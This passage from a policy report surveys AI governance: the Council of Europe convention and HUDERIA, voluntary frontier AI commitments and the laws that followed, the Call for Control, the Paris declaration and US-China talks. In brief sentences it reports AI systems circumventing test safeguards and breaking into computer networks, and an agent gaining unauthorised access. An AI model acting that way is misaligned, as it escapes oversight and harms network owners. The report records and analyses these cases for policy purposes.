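| Risk assessment (article 16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The method, and when to require testing before first use |
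| Bans (article 16) | Assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium | Which uses, if any, to ban |
| Remedies (articles 14 and 15) | Give people enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain | When an effect on human rights is "significant" |
| Oversight (article 26) | Have an independent body to check compliance | Whether to use an existing body |

Suppose a city stops a family's housing benefit after an AI system flags their claim as fraudulent. Under the convention, the state would have to make sure that the city documents how it uses the system, that the family can learn enough to challenge the decision, and that an authority will hear their complaint. But these information rights apply only if the system at least "substantially informed" the decision, and each state defines that phrase. The city could argue that the rights don't apply because an official made the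 decision independently.

When it signs or ratifies, each state must declare how it will deal with companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them. The European Union will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary. Every party has a binding duty to address the risks companies create, so critics who describe companies as exempt go slightly too far. But a government could try to meet that duty with a code of conduct.

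The convention does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit. States need not apply the convention to AI that protects their national security interests, although such uses must still respect other international law. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

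### HUDERIA, the voluntary method

Article 16 requires states to provide for risk assessments but does not explain how to carry them out. The Council filled this gap with HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and more detailed materials for its first stage a year later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary and open to both public bodies and companies.

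Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system that turns out to be biased against certain groups. If a city wanted to use such a system to rank job applicants, it could apply HUDERIA as follows:

1. **Risk analysis.** A team of technical and legal staff describes what the system does, what data it uses and whom it affects. They might find that the developer trained it on the city's past hiring decisions, which favoured men. They then estimate how serious the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. If the risks were trivial, as with software that only schedules interviews, the city could do much less in the later stages. If they outweighed the benefits, it could drop the system.
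2. **Consultation.** The city asks people whom the system might affect, such as past applicants, trade unions and disability groups. They might point out that the system marks down anyone with a gap in employment, which would disadvantage parents and people who have been ill.
3. **Impact assessment.** The team examines each possible harm again in light of what it has heard, and decides which ones to deal with first.
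4. **Mitigation.** The city could change the algorithm, have a person review every rejection and give applicants a way to complain.

The city should repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for example if managers start using the rankings to decide promotions. No outside body has to check the assessment, so a city intent on using the system can rate its risks as low.

The Council states that HUDERIA has no legal effect and is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. The tobacco guidelines had a stronger position because the tobacco convention itself required the parties to propose them, and arbitrators and trade judges later used them as evidence. A court could still use HUDERIA as a guide to good practice, but the Council's disclaimer would make it harder to argue that a state breached article 16 by ignoring HUDERIA.

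### A framework without a protocol article

Unlike the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the climate convention, the AI convention has no article on adopting protocols. Its preamble refers to its "framework character" and says that "further instruments" may supplement it. Article 23 allows the conference of the parties to consider possible supplements, but not to adopt them. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a GPPi policy brief by Hoxtell, suggests that the conference could later receive the power to adopt protocols. For now, the Committee of Ministers holds that power.

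In the convention's title, "framework" mainly means a set of general principles that each state applies through its own laws. The Council of Europe used the word in much the same way for its 1995 convention on national minorities, which has never had a protocol.

The conference has modest powers. It reviews the reports that each state must submit within two years of joining, and it makes non-binding recommendations. It has no fixed meeting schedule. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. The parties to the climate convention still have not adopted theirs after three decades. A similar failure would matter less here because the conference has little power to make decisions.

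Amending the convention is harder still, because the Committee of Ministers must approve the change and then every party must accept it. The explanatory report says this procedure is mainly for minor changes, and that states could make major ones through amending protocols.

Countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, India and Brazil, can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party consents. This helps keep out governments that would ignore the principles, but it also lets any early member stop the treaty from becoming global.

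### How the Council added protocols before

The Council has added protocols to two earlier treaties on digital technology. One of them, its data protection convention, grew out of non-binding resolutions on computerised records that the Committee of Ministers passed in 1973 and 1974.

| Instrument | Opened for signature | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection convention | January 1981 | October 1985 | Basic rules for handling personal data |
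| Additional protocol | November 2001 | July 2004 | Independent regulators and transfers of data abroad |
| Amending protocol | October 2018 | Not yet at the start of 2025 | Modernised rules, including rights concerning automated decisions |
| Cybercrime convention | November 2001 | July 2004 | Common offences and cooperation between police forces |
| First additional protocol | January 2003 | March 2006 | Racist and xenophobic material online |
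| Second additional protocol | May 2022 | Not yet at the start of 2025 | Faster access to electronic evidence abroad |

The AI convention has no article on adopting protocols, but this is not a serious obstacle. The cybercrime convention has none either. Both only let the parties consider "possible supplementation", yet the cybercrime convention's first protocol followed 14 months later.

That first protocol also shows how states can put a rule that some of them cannot accept into a separate agreement. The cybercrime negotiators failed to agree on making racist material a crime, partly because of American free speech law, so they left the subject to a protocol. The United States joined the main convention in 2006 but not the protocol. Governments could likewise put rules for AI companies in a protocol that Norway and the European Union ratify and the United States does not. However, most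 of the protocol's likely members would already have such rules at home.

The data protection convention is a less encouraging precedent. Its first protocol came 20 years after the treaty. Its amending protocol needed ratification by every party, or by 38 parties after five years, and was still several short of 38 at the start of 2025. If AI rules took as long, they could be out of date before they became binding.

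### Who has signed and ratified

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

The European Parliament approved the EU's joining the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU then ratified the convention at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

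Ratification by the EU counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member countries has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed. These include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and several small states. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

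Three ratifications from that group is a modest requirement, and GPPi considered it likely that the convention would enter into force. But governments have been slow to ratify. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and its justice minister praised the flexibility the convention leaves to states. The country still has to study what ratification would require and bring its laws into line, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

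The United States signed the convention under President Biden. GPPi thinks the US is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump, and warns that other countries may follow its lead.

### Does the convention add anything?

Critics have good evidence that the convention adds little. The explanatory report says that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. Parties must already protect people from discrimination, for example, whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. No international body can examine a complaint under the convention, and states are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Campaigners argued that most of the danger comes from private companies, over which the convention gives states the most discretion. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had also always thought the treaty should cover these companies.

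The convention does even less to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has no rules specific to such models. If a company trained a model that could break into computer networks, and tested it only in its own laboratory, the research exclusion would normally apply. The exclusion might not apply if the test itself endangered people's rights, for instance because the model could reach hospital systems outside the laboratory. Even then, the company's government could choose what measures to take. The convention binds neither the United States, where many leading developers are based, nor China.

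Its defenders reply that general principles can gain force through interpretation. The legal scholar Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the convention's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. Climate treaties have already been used this way. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect people from the effects of climate change, and referred to the climate treaties in deciding what the state owed them. If the Court treated the AI convention similarly, the family that lost its housing benefit could gain a stronger claim under the older human rights treaty, which individuals can enforce in court. This would do more to help people harmed by AI in public services than to prevent an accident with a frontier model.

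The other argument is that the convention gives governments a binding agreement to build on and a place to meet. A later protocol could use its definition, reporting system and conference, so negotiators would not have to settle those again. The 1985 ozone convention was similarly thin, and governments agreed on strict controls two and a half years later. But when they adopted that convention, they had already chosen CFCs as the subject of a protocol and set a target date for it. The AI convention does not name a subject or a date for its first protocol, and its conference cannot meet until at least four more signatories ratify.

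## Voluntary commitments on frontier AI

The Council of Europe's convention has no specific rules for the companies that build frontier models. Governments have dealt with those companies mainly through voluntary texts, and since 2024 lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have written parts of these texts into law. Three examples show the extent of this change: the OECD's definition of an AI system, the code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023, and the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

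### The OECD's definition

The OECD's 2019 recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Chatbots exposed two gaps in this definition. A poem is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision, and a model that learns from examples may have objectives that nobody wrote down. In November 2023 the OECD's members added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed for "explicit or implicit" objectives.

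The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by listing programming techniques in an annex. The final Act, in force since August 2024, uses the OECD's new wording but makes autonomy part of the definition, so software that has none falls outside it. The OECD mentions in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy. In the US, Congress put the OECD's 2019 wording into a statute in 2020 and California used a shorter version of the new wording in 2025, so American law now contains both.

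The definition, which began in a voluntary text, spread easily because it imposes no duty by itself. Once it became law, it affected which products the law covered, and officials needed guidance to apply it. In February 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines that explain, for example, why an ordinary spreadsheet is not an AI system.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In October 2023 the G7's leaders adopted a code of conduct through a process they had begun at their Hiroshima summit that May. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a seven-part questionnaire on how organisations carry out the code, and that April it published the first 20 reports. Companies choose whether to take part. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company describes its own conduct, so the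 reports don't prove that companies do what they claim.

Several of the 11 actions now have a counterpart in law.

| Action in the code | Binding counterpart |
|---|---|
| Report publicly on what a system can and cannot do | California requires a public report with each new frontier model; the EU requires technical documentation |
| Share information about incidents | California and the EU require reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
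| Protect models against theft and intrusion | The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest models; California requires large developers to publish their approach |
| Mark AI-generated content, where feasible | The EU requires machine-readable marking |
| Give priority to AI for the world's greatest challenges | No counterpart in these laws |

The resemblance does not show that the code caused the laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the Hiroshima summit. China, which is not in the G7, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Under the Act, the EU's codes of practice should take "international approaches" into account, so the G7 text could influence them, but European lawmakers would probably have regulated most of these subjects anyway.

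Japan led the work on the code as G7 chair in 2023 but has kept it voluntary at home. Its AI law of May 2025 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, but sets no penalties for companies that ignore the guidelines.

### The Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

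About a dozen companies published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August. Since each company chose its own thresholds, two companies could keep the promise equally well while accepting very different risks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the clearest link to Seoul. Its opening findings state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently. The EU took up the same ideas in a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains binding duties under the AI Act, so a company that declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

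| Seoul commitment | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to manage the risks | Publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define levels of risk and criteria for accepting them | Describe the thresholds used to identify catastrophic risk |
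| Do not develop or deploy if the risk stays above the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No general duty; the company must follow its own framework |
| Explain how outsiders are involved | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Describe any use of outside evaluators |

Suppose a company finds that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. Under the Seoul text, it should not release the model. Under the EU code, it should not release the model if the risk is unacceptable by the criteria in its own framework, and the AI Office can question those criteria. Under SB 53, releasing the model breaks the law if the company's published framework rules out release, but may be legal if the company promised only to weigh the risks.

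New York nearly made the commitment not to deploy dangerous models legally binding. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version drops the ban and follows California's approach.

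### Scope, penalties and dates

The laws apply to few companies, and the size of the penalties varies greatly.

| Law | Main scope | Highest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
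| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only to developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | In force from January 2027 |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. A penalty that small may influence a large company less than the publicity the California law brings.

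Unlike the laws in the other two states, Illinois's law requires large developers to have independent auditors check their compliance, so a regulator does not have to rely on the company's own account. South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks since January 2026, but the highest fine under its law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

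### Promises that became weaker

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework of this kind in 2023 and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be true, but the same argument applies to almost any unilateral promise to stop, including the one companies made in Seoul.

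California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. It allows a large developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to ignore its policy, but not to weaken it. The EU code is somewhat stricter. Anthropic has signed the code, so it is still committed to not proceeding with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, whatever its competitors do.

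Governments can also undo binding rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

By September 2026 the Trump administration wanted companies to promise more, though still voluntarily. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred name for AI. According to AP, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its written terms partly overlap with Illinois's audit law, and its signatories include Meta, which had refused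 to sign the EU code. The accord could prepare companies for a federal statute, or give them a reason to argue that one is unnecessary.

### The United Nations and its opponents

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. An independent scientific panel of 40 experts is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its formal result is a summary by its two chairs rather than a negotiated text. The Dialogue therefore has even less power than the Council of Europe's conference, although every UN member can attend.

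UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief in September 2026 and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute, according to Elbalad News.

The United States has opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. His objection covers any international body with authority over American developers, but not agreements between governments as such.

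China has taken nearly the opposite position. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported a role for the UN, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The proposals emphasise respect for each country's sovereignty and developing countries' access to the technology. Many governments find this appealing, but the proposals commit China to few limits on its own developers. The proposed organisation could share technology and training without inspecting any frontier models.

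### The Call for Control

A third group of governments wants to start with oversight of the most capable models. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It followed incidents in which AI systems had circumvented test safeguards and broken into real computer networks. The Call has three parts:

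- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments** and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region gain access to trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

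The last point builds on the Seoul commitments, in which each company set its own thresholds and promised to respond when a model reached them. Under the Call, governments would meet when a model crossed a threshold. The text does not yet specify the thresholds or what governments would do at the meeting. The demand for "mandatory" testing is also addressed to companies, but only a law could make testing mandatory for a company that disagrees.

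The Finnish presidency listed 22 signatories at the launch. Some news reports, such as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), reported this as 22 countries, but two of the signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. They include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remains open to others. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The leading developers are in the United States and China.

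Its organisers disagree about which institution or forum to use next. InfoCom, citing *Politico*, reports that Stubb would personally prefer a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. Støre sees the G7 and the G20 as more focused forums. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, which made the text easier to sign.

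Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argued that a global agreement would be too slow, taking years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but a treaty could still help, because a European prosecutor who can fine an American company that sells in Europe has much less power over a Chinese laboratory that doesn't.

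### What France and Britain would sign

Seven weeks later, France and Britain did join a declaration on frontier AI, agreed at a remote meeting of governments and companies that President Macron convened on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as the next step after the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the September Call. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Earlier reports gave different totals, probably because signatures were still coming in.

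Some of the promises are more specific than those in older texts. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also acknowledge the problem that users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download and modify.

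However, the Paris text has weaker requirements on stopping than the Seoul text. A developer must be able to shut a model down, but the declaration doesn't specify when it must do so, which means a company could comply without ever shutting one down.

The Paris signatories also commit to comply, under the oversight of "competent national authorities", with the safety standards those authorities establish or recognise. The commitment therefore requires more in France, where the AI Act applies, than in a country without such standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

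The French communiqué sets no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join, although Google and Meta had signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord. Britain plans to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the G20 in 2027, where the United States and China will both take part.

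### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to US export controls. The two countries nonetheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

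At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. They match closely, except that the Chinese government wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", and promised the next exchange "in" rather than "by" November. Trump did not treat the deal as a step towards regulation. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

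Before the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a television interview on 20 November, he instead announced an agreement on military use. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

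Those two rules are different. A drone that selects and attacks a supply truck without human approval breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second, because attacking one truck is hardly a major action. The second rule would add little to what the two governments were willing to discuss in the talks on autonomous weapons. Xi's own statement was more general, calling for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

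Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump told reporters the two countries would introduce "joint guardrails" and later spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump gave no details. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or counted the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

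Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. China would hear of a break-in that did no damage under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's, and each government would have an incentive to treat an embarrassing incident as too minor to report.

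### Is national law replacing a treaty?

Legislation has already made some voluntary commitments on frontier AI binding. California enacted SB 53 only 16 months after developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and no foreign government could block it. Most of the leading Western developers have their headquarters in California or sell in the EU, so a treaty that required them to publish a safety framework would now change little. It would mainly extend the duty to developers elsewhere, especially in China, which regulates AI through its own licensing and content rules.

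These laws are less secure than a treaty, though. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Other countries have no say in either process, whereas withdrawing from a treaty usually requires notice and other governments would object.

National laws could also be a step toward an international rule on incidents. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would each first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't pass on warnings it doesn't receive. Existing rules are a partial start, but an emergency channel would need faster domestic reporting than most of them require. California generally allows a developer 15 days to report, New York 72 hours, and the EU code between two and 15 days depending on the harm. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when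 there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but an AI agent could break into foreign networks and spread without meeting that test.

Domestic regulation can make companies want international rules. American makers of CFCs came to support limits abroad once they expected limits at home. AI companies are under some of the same pressure, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, as Reuters reported. But a company facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois most needs a single federal law, which Congress can pass without negotiating with China.

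Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it had no assurance that its competitors would also pause. A country that orders its developers to stop at a dangerous threshold has the same problem with rival countries, which makes this the one duty that national law is poorly suited to impose. The EU code includes a version of it, but the United States and China have no comparable rule in force, and neither has offered to negotiate one.

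## When voluntary rules became binding and when they did not

Nine of the twelve sets of voluntary rules in the table led to a binding text, between one and 33 years later. These periods are measured from the voluntary text to the adoption of the binding one, which often took several more years to enter into force.

| Subject | Advisory text | Binding step | Years | Trigger | Who could block it | Result |
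|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident warnings | IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 1 | Chernobyl | No single state; three consents were enough | 136 parties, but each judges whether it must report |
| Frontier AI safety frameworks | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | 1 | Uneven reporting by companies | No foreign government | Large developers must publish frameworks |
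| Hazardous waste | Cairo Guidelines, 1987 | Basel Convention, 1989 | 2 | Swiss and Hungarian proposal, then dumping scandals | No single state after adoption | Exporters need written consent |
| Greenhouse gases | Aim of returning to 1990 levels, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5 | Scheduled review | Russia, after the United States left | Modest cuts; no targets after 2020 |
| AI in general | OECD recommendation, 2019 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 5 | No single event | The United States and the EU, in practice | Not yet in force |
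| Ozone | UNEP call for reductions, 1980 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 7 | New evidence; American industry's change of position | States using over a third of the chemicals | Phase-out of about 99% |
| Genetic resources | Bonn Guidelines, 2002 | Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | 8 | Developing countries' demand for a share of profits | Any party, by consensus practice | In force since 2014, without the United States |
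| Traded chemicals | London Guidelines with consent rule, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 9 | Importers' demand that exporters respect refusals | Any party can stop a new listing | Binding consent, but not for chrysotile |
| Tobacco | WHO resolutions from 1970 | WHO's tobacco convention, 2003 | 33 | Growing sales in poorer countries; leaked industry documents | No single state; two-thirds of the Assembly could adopt it | Most detail is still in guidelines |
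| Reactor safety | IAEA standards, revised in 1988 | None for the standards | – | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Just over a third of the parties | Non-binding declaration in 2015 |
| Autonomous weapons | Eleven principles, 2019 | None | – | None so far | Any party | Talks continue until 2028 |
| State conduct in cyberspace | Eleven norms, 2015 | None | – | Large attacks in 2017 | Any state in the talks | Permanent forum, same norms |

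The three rules that became binding fastest mainly require governments to inform others about an accident or a shipment of waste, or companies to inform others about how they manage risks. The three that never became binding restrict what governments do themselves or license at home. A rule's subject seems to matter more than its age, since the reactor standards were older than the guidelines on accident warnings. The Rotterdam Convention is an exception, because it also deals mostly with information and consent but took nine years.

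### How long a protocol takes

Two protocols developed from the general duties in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. An exporter of modified seeds, for example, needs the importing country's agreement before the first shipment for planting. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants to study a medicinal plant from another country may need that country's consent and must agree to share the benefits.

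Villalobos and Maas measure the delay between a parent treaty and its protocol from one entry into force to the next. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention by four months, while the delay was ten years for the Cartagena Protocol, 11 for Kyoto and 21 for Nagoya. The four-month figure is misleading, as they partly acknowledge, because states took three and a half years to bring the Vienna Convention into force. Counting from adoption separates the time governments needed to agree from the time they needed to ratify.

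| Protocol | Years from adopting the framework to adopting the protocol | Further years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal (ozone) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Kyoto (climate) | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Cartagena (modified organisms) | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Tobacco smuggling | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Basel liability | 10.7 | Not in force after almost 27 |
| Nagoya (genetic resources) | 18.4 | 4.0 |

Villalobos and Maas report Matz-Lück's pessimistic explanation for such delays, which is that governments that need a framework convention are probably already in a stalemate, and the protocol's negotiators will inherit it. The climate treaties fit this explanation well. The United States refused a binding target in 1992 and stayed out of Kyoto. The Cartagena talks also collapsed in 1999, when a group of crop exporters including the United States, Canada and Argentina rejected the draft, though governments agreed on a text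 the next year.

But the ozone negotiators inherited a stalemate too, and they overcame it in two and a half years, after the evidence and the interests of American companies had changed. A long gap between a convention and its protocol doesn't always mean deadlock, because the parties may start negotiating late. The biodiversity convention's parties did not open negotiations on what became the Nagoya Protocol until 2004, and the tobacco convention's parties started theirs on smuggling in 2008. Matz-Lück's argument works better as a warning than as a prediction, because a framework does little to end a stalemate unless something outside the talks changes.

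### The cyber norms

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. The UN General Assembly asked all countries to be guided by the norms.

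Governments have reaffirmed the norms several times since then without making them binding. In 2025 they replaced a series of temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive meeting in July 2026 and discussed how states carry out the norms, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Russia and several other countries wanted new rules to be legally binding, while the United States and most Western governments wanted them to stay voluntary.

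PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* describes a Russian draft resolution in the General Assembly that favours a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. This preference does not mean that Russia wants stricter limits on its own hackers. France said Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles Russia defends in the General Assembly, and Ukraine accused it of trying to control or paralyse the new body. Russia called its text neutral. Western governments have long suspected that such a treaty would help states control information at home, so they and Russia disagree about what the rules should contain as well as whether they should be binding.

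Governments disagree even about who may attend the Global Mechanism. A single government's objection can exclude an outside organisation, and governments blocked 50 of the 92 that applied in 2026 (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). Russia objected to 43 of them. Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian organisations.

A norm could also become binding through custom, without a treaty. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that states already have a legal duty not to knowingly let others cause harm from their territory, and that nobody has applied it. Its example is fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which it says have taken about $75 billion from victims since 2020. But the UN texts list this rule among the voluntary norms and use the word "should",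 and governments disagree about whether it is also law in cyberspace. As long as they disagree, it will be hard to show that states accept the rule as law.

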